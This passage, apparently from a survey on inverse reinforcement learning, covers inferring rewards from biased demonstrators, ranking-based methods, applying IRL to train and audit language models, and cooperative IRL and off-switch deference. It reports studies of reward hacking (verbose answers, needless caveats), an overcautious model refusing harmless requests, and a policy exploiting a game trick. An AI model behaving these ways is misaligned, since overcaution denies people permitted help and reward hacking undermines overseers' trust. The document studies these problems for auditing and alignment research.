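The explanation that people would accept is probably more complex than these. It has to specify how far each decision falls short of the person's own goals, and the policy alone does not contain that information. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next. This part of the argument is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. The result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol.

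Other measures of simplicity work no better. Counting running time as well as length leaves the indifferent pair almost as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the pairs above, but an explanation that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet this requirement.

The analyst instead needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One is that people usually choose what is better for them, which excludes the anti-rational planner. Another is that the crisps' undiscounted total of −1 is the woman's real preference. This is an assumption because the 73% would also fit the view that her wishes at the moment of choice are what count. People judge each other's motives all the time, and their judgements often agree, so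 they must share many such assumptions.

Observing the calculation behind a demonstrator's action could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand, and decides to call. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two explanations have opposite rewards and lead to the same action, but an observer could tell them apart by the calculation that produced it. To do so, the observer must know what each part of the calculation represents, which is hard to work out for a brain.

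None of this affects imitation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy and can predict every action perfectly, so the observer could also copy them perfectly. The competing explanations all generate the same policy, so an imitator can use any of them, including the one in which the woman wants nothing.

### Learning the bias from data

Guessing a demonstrator's bias wrongly can do more harm than ignoring the bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An analyst who explains this by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student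 could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, by training a neural network to predict a demonstrator's policy from a map and a reward. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They also needed a second assumption, and tried two alternatives. The first was that the rewards are known for some tasks, so they trained the network on 7,000 such tasks and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

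They tested these methods on 12 simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids. The demonstrators included an optimal one, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted one, and ones that over- or underestimated the risk of slipping, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal plan for the inferred reward would earn, averaged over the demonstrators, and how often each method predicted a demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved:

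| Planner used for inference | Reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 54–62% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 54–63% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 55–63% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 56–64% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 2.6% | 62–73% |

The last method predicted each of the 12 demonstrators better than the other methods did, but its rewards were almost useless. The planner and the reward worked only as a pair, and nothing ensured that the reward would work with another planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for this. The result also shows a limit of testing an inferred reward on held-out situations, because this method would have scored best on such a test.

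Learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned inaccurately. For the optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with exact planning raised the reward earned from 86.9% to 98.1%. Exact planning that assumed a near-optimal demonstrator scored 88–99% on all six demonstrators without noise, compared with 81–92% for the planner learned from known rewards. On two of the noisy demonstrators, however, exact planning scored only about 9%. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

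Recent work models the assumed bias in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models what people attend to when they plan. It also notes that artificial agents trained without regard to human biases cooperate poorly with people, so an accurate model of bias matters for predicting people too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes setting the assumed rationality β separately for each human judgement that developers use to train AI models. Earlier methods adjust β for a whole type of question or group of judges. If a question tends to provoke a bias, they give less weight to every answer, including those from people who avoided the bias.

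### When mistakes carry information

A bias that the analyst understands can make behaviour more informative. If the woman with the crisps did not discount, her choices would depend only on the total of −1, however far ahead she made them, so choices between the same two options could not reveal the separate values of the pleasure and the illness. But if the analyst knows that she is short-sighted with k = 1, her choices at two different delays give two equations, x + y/2 = 1 and x/6 + y/7 = −0.07. Solving them gives x = 3 for the pleasure and y = −4 for the illness.

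Chan, Critch and Dragan studied this effect in *Human irrationality*. They simulated biases by altering parts of the equation for optimal planning, such as the discounting, the perceived probabilities or the rewards. They compared biased demonstrators with a rational one in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards, always using the correct model for inference. Every type of bias except an exaggerated response to losses had some setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, though many other settings revealed less.

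They found the same in a driving simulator. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences were. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead merged too, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they overtook by leaving the road. The four possible rewards were equally likely at the start, so a demonstration could reveal at most 2 bits:

| Steps planned ahead | Information about the reward | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Return from the inferred reward |
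|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.81 bits | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.01 bits | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of reward weights, and the return is scaled so that the best is 1. The drivers who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about what they wanted, yet a car that optimised the reward inferred from their driving still earned 86% of the best return. Someone who wanted only a capable car might not notice how little it had learned about the drivers' preferences.

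Boltzmann noise can help for a similar reason. The frequency of mistakes shows how strong the demonstrator's preferences are, which optimal behaviour does not show. Chan et al. prove that in some problems optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while the full Boltzmann policy identifies it exactly.

These benefits depend on a good model of the bias. When the demonstrator was systematically biased and the analyst assumed Boltzmann rationality, inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But the model did not have to be exact. It was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption if the analyst knew the type of bias but not its strength, or modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula. The paper suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This would help an analyst learn their preferences, but it would make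 the demonstrations worse to imitate.

Demonstrators who are still learning also make mistakes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a machine with two buttons, one of which usually delivers an apple and the other a banana. If the machine is broken, so that each button delivers either fruit with equal probability, a person who knows this has no reason to favour a button, and her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers. If she doesn't know, she will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit she likes and switch after getting the other, which reveals her preference.

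Giles and Chan also built an environment with four possible rewards that differ only by shaping, so an analyst cannot tell them apart by watching a fixed Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, however much behaviour is observed. After 500 episodes, the analyst had learned nothing from the fixed demonstrator but had identified the true reward from a learner with β = 5. This works because the learner starts without knowing the values and adjusts its estimates after each reward, so its early behaviour depends on rewards whose effects later cancel out. In a grid with 25 possible rewards, learners were more informative than fixed demonstrators when both were noisy, and less informative when both were fairly reliable.

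The analyst has to know that the demonstrator is learning. When Giles and Chan treated a learner in the grid as if it were not learning, the probability they assigned to the true reward had barely risen from 4% after 181 episodes. Inference was worst for the earliest episodes, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the problem theoretically for learners whose average regret shrinks to zero and learners who gradually approach a Boltzmann policy. For each kind, it proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that other guarantees are impossible.

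### When can a learner do better than the demonstrator?

A learner that copies the woman eats the crisps 73% of the time and loses 0.73 units per afternoon by her own standards. A learner that optimises the reward inferred under Boltzmann rationality always eats them and loses 1 unit. One that optimises the reward inferred with the correct model of her behaviour never eats them and loses nothing. Inferring preferences from an imperfect demonstrator can therefore be better or worse than copying, depending on the behavioural model.

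Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis got the good result because their simulated demonstrators made only the random mistakes that the method assumed. They also explain why many other methods stay close to the demonstrator. Maximum entropy methods guarantee a policy similar to the demonstrator's, which limits how much better or worse the learner can be. The game-theoretic method of Syed and Schapire has no such upper limit, but it never beat the demonstrator in these experiments, perhaps because it is designed for the worst case.

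If the mistakes aren't purely random, the learner needs some other evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to do. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network r(s) to give higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations. It models the probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i as

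P(j better than i) = exp(Σ_j r(s)) / (exp(Σ_i r(s)) + exp(Σ_j r(s)))

where each sum runs over the states in one demonstration. The network learns what separates good attempts from bad ones, and a new policy can then go further in the same direction. An ordinary IRL method looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations look good, and a reward of zero everywhere does this trivially. A single pair with a clear winner is enough to rule that reward out.

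Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs and rankings by true score. They compared it with GAIL and with a form of behavioural cloning that doesn't need to see the demonstrator's actions. Each score for a method is the best average from three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
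| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four, but the rewards it learned were less reliable than these scores suggest. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning. In Q*bert, it poorly predicted the scores of better play. The Q*bert policy got its huge score from a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that appeared in none of the demonstrations. So even a score 40 times the demonstrator's is weak evidence that a method has learned what the demonstrator wanted.

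The rankings did not have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. Crowdworkers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations judged only 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It also worked on most of the simulated robot tasks when Brown and colleagues simply ranked a learning program's attempts from earliest to latest.

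A ranking could correct the woman's mistake too. If she ranks her days each Friday, the days without crisps should come out ahead, and the learned reward would have the right sign. But the ranking must be free of the bias that affected her behaviour, and it might not be if she ranked her days with the bag in front of her.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduces D-REX, a method that needs no human rankings. D-REX clones the demonstrator, adds increasing random noise to the clone, and ranks the noisier versions as worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. In the crisps example it rises, because the clone takes the crisps 73% of the time and a completely random policy takes them only 50% of the time. The random policy is better by her own preferences, but D-REX would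 rank it as worse and learn that she wants the crisps. The assumption that noise makes performance worse is reasonable for a clumsy pilot, but not for someone who regularly gives in to temptation.

Several imperfect demonstrators can also be more useful than one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes that they share a reward and that the analyst knows a limit on how much each of them loses through mistakes. The method keeps only the rewards under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit. If the reward for the crisps is either 1 or −1, the woman loses 0.27 under the first and 0.73 under the second, so a limit of 0.75 leaves both possible. If a colleague with the same tastes takes the crisps 10% of the time and loses at most 0.2, the reward must be −1, because under a reward of 1 the colleague would lose 0.9. The method uses these limits where others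 use a behavioural model, and a limit that is too tight will exclude the true reward, as a limit of 0.5 for the woman would have done here.

Without such extra evidence, more data cannot make up for a demonstrator's mistakes. Villin and colleagues prove that if an expert acts on a slightly wrong version of its own reward, the resulting loss carries over to the learned reward, and further demonstrations cannot remove it.

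### Inferring values from other values

A person's other values are also evidence of what they want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) points out that people care about many things that their behaviour never shows. Hardly anyone has had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can infer it from the fact that people value their health. De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could make such inferences too, because people value many things as means to something else.

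He gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −10 and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't value the vaccination for its own sake, it is worth 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 to her. An IRL algorithm that observes her getting vaccinated may infer that she enjoys it. That reward predicts her behaviour until a new strain makes the vaccine useless. She will then stop getting vaccinated, but the algorithm will still expect her to. The algorithm also can't predict from this reward that she would welcome a different way of avoiding flu.

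Such inferences could correct the mistake about the crisps. If an analyst knows that the woman wants to feel well and that she believes crisps make her ill, the analyst has a reason to doubt that she wants them, however often she takes them. But the analyst first has to learn her more basic values. If the analyst infers them from behaviour, that again requires a behavioural model, so the proposal adds to the normative assumptions and does not replace them. The argument is philosophical, and de Font-Reaulx reports no experiments.

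He also leaves open what a machine should do when a preference rests on a false belief. Someone may value smoking only because they think it has little effect on their health. Their behaviour, their answers to questions and their present preferences would all indicate that they want to smoke, but inferring this perfectly would not determine whether the machine should help them do it.

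## What has been found when inverse reinforcement learning is applied to language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the model is the policy. The dynamics are trivial because choosing a token just adds it to the text. Some researchers use IRL to train a model to imitate answers written by experts. Others use it to infer the reward behind a trained model's behaviour, treating the model as the demonstrator, which is closer to preference elicitation.

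### Training on demonstrations

Developers usually follow a model's initial training with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which adjusts the model to make a set of example answers as probable as possible. This is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recommends IRL instead because the regret of cloning can grow with the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues' analysis weakens this argument.

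Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give a different reason to think about rewards. A maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method and wording, and it may be much simpler to describe what makes a solution correct than how a particular expert writes. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the reward belongs to a limited set 𝓡 and let the expert choose among correct answers in any way, whereas Foster and colleagues assume that the expert's policy belongs to a limited set Π.

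If the expert never errs, the second assumption is weaker. Each policy in Π defines a reward that accepts exactly the answers the policy sometimes gives, so a small Π always yields an equally small 𝓡. A small 𝓡 does not guarantee a small Π, because a single reward that accepts two answers to a question fits infinitely many experts, who give the two answers in different proportions.

Choosing the policy that makes the training data most probable can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose the possible answers to every question are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. The first is correct, so the expert always answers 0. The second reward permits a policy that answers 0 on every question in the training data and 1 on every other question. This policy makes the data as probable as possible, but it is wrong on every new question. Restricting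 the learner to policies that choose evenly among the accepted answers does not solve the problem. Suppose the true reward accepts 11 answers, another candidate accepts 10, only one answer is on both lists, and the expert always gives that one. The policy for the true reward gives this answer with probability 1/11, and the policy for the other reward gives it with probability 1/10, so the learner picks the other reward's policy and is right 10% of the time.

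Joshi and colleagues' own method gives every candidate reward a weight, starting at 1, and chooses the answer with the highest total weight among the rewards that count it as correct. After seeing the expert's answer, the method removes the rewards that count that answer as wrong. It then doubles the weight of each remaining reward that counts the method's own answer as wrong, without ever being told whether that answer was wrong. The total weight cannot grow, because the rewards favoring the method's answer had at least as much weight as those favoring the expert's. But each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, so the method makes at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes, or nine for 1,000 candidates. With m demonstrations from an expert who never errs, a version for unseen questions falls short of the expert by order log|𝓡|/m.

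This result is about imitation, since the learner does well under every reward that fits the demonstrations and need not discover which is true. It is also still theoretical, because a direct implementation has to store a weight for every candidate reward, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward. The failures of likelihood training are worst cases too, and Joshi and colleagues leave open how much a model's earlier training helps to avoid them.

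Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested whether inferring a reward from demonstrations improves a model more than SFT on them does. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and another model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. As in GAIL, the reward comes from a classifier, which is trained to tell the expert's answers from the model's own. Despite the title, the expert was another language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. A third model compared the trained models' answers with those of the original 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates without ties. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model, and here it trained the model to favour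 the expert's answers over its own.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | not reported |
| SFT, then maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | not reported |

Training on the inferred reward therefore improved the model beyond SFT, even though both used the same demonstrations. PARED's advantage over maximising the two raw scores directly did not carry over to a second model, Gemma 3. There, PARED raised the win rate after SFT from 50.1% to 61.8%, but maximising the scores directly raised it to 75.9%. All these figures depend on a single judge, which may favour certain styles.

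PARED's reward was a poor description of what made the demonstrations good. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted it only once, it had a positive weight on length, and the model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated the model's answer as more expert-like than the expert's in about 92% of pairs, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier throughout training kept the answers near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate in the table. As in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the imitation succeeded because the reward kept changing to correct the latest policy, not because any one reward was right.

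### From an early test to reasoning models

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier shown that IRL can be a small addition to SFT. For each token a of a demonstration, their method minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ(log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′))²

The first term is the SFT loss. The expression in brackets is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula assigns to the token, so the second term penalises large implied rewards. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT. The method did as well as SFT or slightly better on summarisation, translation and maths problems, with models of up to about 3 billion parameters, and its answers were more varied.

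Letting the model practise on its own text made its answers even more varied but hardly improved its scores. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a model cannot take back a token it has written, so practice does less to teach it to recover from mistakes.

They also checked whether the implied rewards were related to answer quality. In a version with some practice, the rank correlation between an answer's total reward and a standard quality score was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths. With plain SFT, it was close to zero. The rewards from the version with practice therefore contained some information about quality, but very little about whether a maths answer was correct.

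Later methods rely more on learning from the model's own answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to compare expert answers with the model's, so that a model can learn to reason on tasks without an automatic checker. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a checker, and on poetry writing it beat the other methods tested. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses expert answers only to train the judge, so the model can develop its own reasoning and nobody has to write out the expert's reasoning. Wiliński and colleagues describe two more methods from 2026. VARL combines a classifier like theirs with an automatic checker, to stop the model from exploiting the checker. EBFT matches average features of the expert's answers, as Abbeel and Ng did, but takes the features from inside a frozen language model.

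A classifier may also learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. This matters little if the aim is to copy the expert, but a reward for sounding like GPT-5.1 is a poor measure of what readers want. Sun and van der Schaar, who wrote the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), tried to avoid this problem in 2024 by comparing a model's answers after SFT with the same model's answers before it.

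### Inferring what a trained model optimises

The other use starts from a model that developers have trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to score highly on the reward model without moving too far from its original behaviour. If π₀ is the model before this training, the best policy for a reward R is

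π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, β sets how strongly the training holds the model back, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

An auditor who can compare the model before and after training can therefore work out the reward up to one unknown constant per prompt. If training made an answer twice as likely, its reward is 0.69β higher than that of an answer to the same prompt whose probability did not change.

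A weakness of such audits is that the formula produces a reward function for any change in behaviour, even one caused by copying a different author's style, where no reward was involved. Unless the training maximised a reward and came close to the best policy, the inferred reward only restates how the model changed.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested inverse reinforcement learning on language models whose training reward they knew. They mixed one answer from the trained model with four from the original model and trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer. They used the network's score for each answer as the recovered reward. Across five reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both rewards favored the same answer in 84% to 88% of pairs.

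They then trained the original model again on the recovered reward and compared it with the RLHF-trained model. For comparison, they tried SFT on the trained model's answers, and DPO with those answers as the preferred ones:

| Model | True reward | Win rate against the RLHF-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| SFT on the trained model's answers | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
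| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| RLHF-trained | 4.55 | 50.0% |

DPO did slightly better than the recovered reward, even though it produces no separate reward. Successful retraining therefore shows that a method has reproduced the model's behaviour, but is weak evidence that it has found the objective.

The direct comparison with the known reward is better evidence, but its result depends on which answers the researchers compare. For example, the Mirage reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze looked nearly perfect when compared on the expert's own steps. Even an exact match would identify only the reward used in training, and the model might have learned habits that earned this reward in training but not pursue it in unfamiliar situations. Beigi and colleagues say their method needs to recover only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward.

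A recovered reward can still help find faults. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into features and looked for those that were unusually high on known examples of *reward hacking*, meaning answers that score well without being good. In a model that had learned to write at length, they found 22 such features, for habits such as restating the question's content and adding needless caveats. In an overcautious model, penalising the features they found cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%, which shows that the features have some connection with the behaviour. However, the auditor needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so the method is less suited to finding faults that nobody suspects.

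### Keeping several possible objectives

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian IRL to infer a probability distribution over rewards. They trained models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then paired each trained model's answers with those of the original model, assumed that the trained model's answer was usually better, and inferred a reward that is a weighted sum of the model's internal features. The recovered reward ranked the trained model's answer first in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model. In a second test, on helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both sizes.

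Bou and colleagues processed the data in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. Compared with a single round, this left accuracy almost unchanged (75.2% against 76.0%) but made the posterior far narrower, with the logarithm of its volume measure falling from −196 to −897. Their conclusion that the rounds remove ambiguity about the reward is doubtful. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in parts, so if both runs used the same data, the difference comes from the approximation. If the single round used less data, its posterior would be expected to be wider. In either case, a narrow posterior can still be wrong, as in the example of the woman and the crisps.

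The distribution was more clearly useful for showing where the reward was unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection using the uncertainty of the recovered reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 using the average reward and below 0.6 using the toxicity classifier.

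Retraining also exposed a flaw in the first round's reward that accuracy did not. A model trained on that reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. Retraining can therefore expose a bad reward, but success shows only that the reward is good enough to make this model less toxic, and many different rewards might do that.

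Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Insights from the Inverse*, which studied two small models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models against a toxicity classifier, then looked for a reward that separated outputs after training from those before it by a wide margin. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Both were slightly more accurate than the true reward.

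That last result shows why predicting labels is a poor test of an audit. A perfect copy of the training reward would have made the same errors as the original, but the recovered rewards predicted the labels more accurately. This shows that they can detect toxicity, not that they match the training objective. The result was likely because Joselowitz and colleagues used non-toxic sentences as the trained model's outputs and toxic ones as the original model's.

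Their retraining test gave mixed evidence. For the smaller model, toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the true reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the true reward lowered toxicity only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so there was little improvement for the recovered reward to reproduce.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Several of these rewards classified sentences equally well but gave them very different scores, with some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. The model had only one training reward, so this variety shows that the data were not enough to identify it. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength, because it may reflect the range of human preferences. A follow-up, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the pairs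 that the recovered reward got wrong or scored almost equally, and reports better results than earlier IRL methods.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

Reward models in RLHF and rewards inferred from demonstrations often have the same mathematical form, but they learn from different behaviour. When a person compares two answers, the reward model predicts her choice with the formula that T-REX uses for rankings. When an expert writes an answer, the corresponding probability of answer y is

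exp R(x, y) / Σ_z exp R(x, z)

where the sum covers every answer z that the expert could have written. Nobody can compute this sum for ordinary text, so most methods use the learner's own answers as the alternatives. The inferred reward then depends on which answers those happen to be, as PARED's weight on length did.

If a manager ends every email with "Best wishes" out of habit, a reward inferred from her emails will strongly favour that ending, and an assistant that copies her should use it. But if she compares two emails that differ only in how they end, she may pick each half the time, which shows that she has no preference between the endings. Comparisons can also cover answers no expert would write, and they let people judge work they could not produce themselves.

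Comparisons are therefore better suited to learning what people prefer, and demonstrations to copying what experts do. Both still need a behavioural model, since a judge can be biased too. Comparisons are informative about preferences because a person has judged both answers. Bou and colleagues assumed that the trained model's answer in each pair was better instead of having people judge, so their pairs contain no more information about human preferences than the two models' behaviour does.

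*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups training methods by whether they learn from automatic checkers, preferences or demonstrations, but developers can combine these sources. Wulfmeier and colleagues hope to add demonstrations to the comparisons that developers already use, and a method called AIHF learns one reward from both. But a single reward may not fit both kinds of data. If the manager writes long emails but prefers short ones when she compares them, the analyst has to decide whether her writing or her comparisons better reflect what she wants.

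## Which of the two purposes does AI alignment need?

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems act in line with what people want or value. For work that skilled people already do well, imitation may be enough. A system meant to do better than people also needs to know what they want, and nobody has found a reliable way to learn this from behaviour alone. Researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for one, settle for something closer to imitation, or stop using preferences as the target.

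### A game between a person and a robot

Stuart Russell and his colleagues have made the best-known case for learning preferences. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential and easier to control. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already formalized a version of this idea.

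"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" begins with two flaws in the simple plan of inferring a person's reward and giving it to a robot. First, if the person wants coffee, the robot will want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have some. Second, ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there. But making coffee efficiently would teach the robot less than explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee.

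In cooperative IRL (CIRL), a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. Each sees what the other does. Since both receive the person's reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer doesn't have to add separate rewards for teaching or learning.

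In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She therefore earns 0.02 less from what she makes herself and 4.1 more from what the robot makes.

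Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot then infers that θ is exactly 0.5, which is usually wrong but leads to the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that acting as an expert is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot that expects expert behaviour. They prove only that such cases exist, and the gain can be small. In this example, teaching raises the average total reward from 69 to 69.3.

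They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. The expert demonstrations went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrations could also visit a second good area. The robot inferred rewards more accurately from the teaching demonstrations and had lower regret. Someone who wanted to copy a skilled navigator would still prefer the expert's route.

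The simulated teachers knew how the robot learned, but real people may not. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) objects that people may find it easier to perform a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher has to think about the robot's learning as well as the task. Computing the best strategies is also hard. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one step is enough. The person chooses an action that sets her goal apart from the alternatives, and the robot interprets it as a deliberate signal. Standard inference from behaviour can't identify the goal in these games, because some actions look equivalent as ways of doing the task. They tested this on a simple block-building example.

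In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games, the wider family that includes CIRL, "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said designing current systems as solutions to these games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about objectives were not good enough. He described ordinary IRL as "basically a type of imitation learning" and did not expect imitation to be enough for more advanced systems.

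### When does an uncertain robot defer?

A robot that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to let her switch it off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that this happens when the robot treats her decision to stop it as evidence about what she wants. Suppose the robot's plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets her decide and she stops only bad plans, the average is 6.

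The benefit of deferring depends on her judgement. If she decides wrongly with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by deferring only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, deferring is better only if e is below 0.05.

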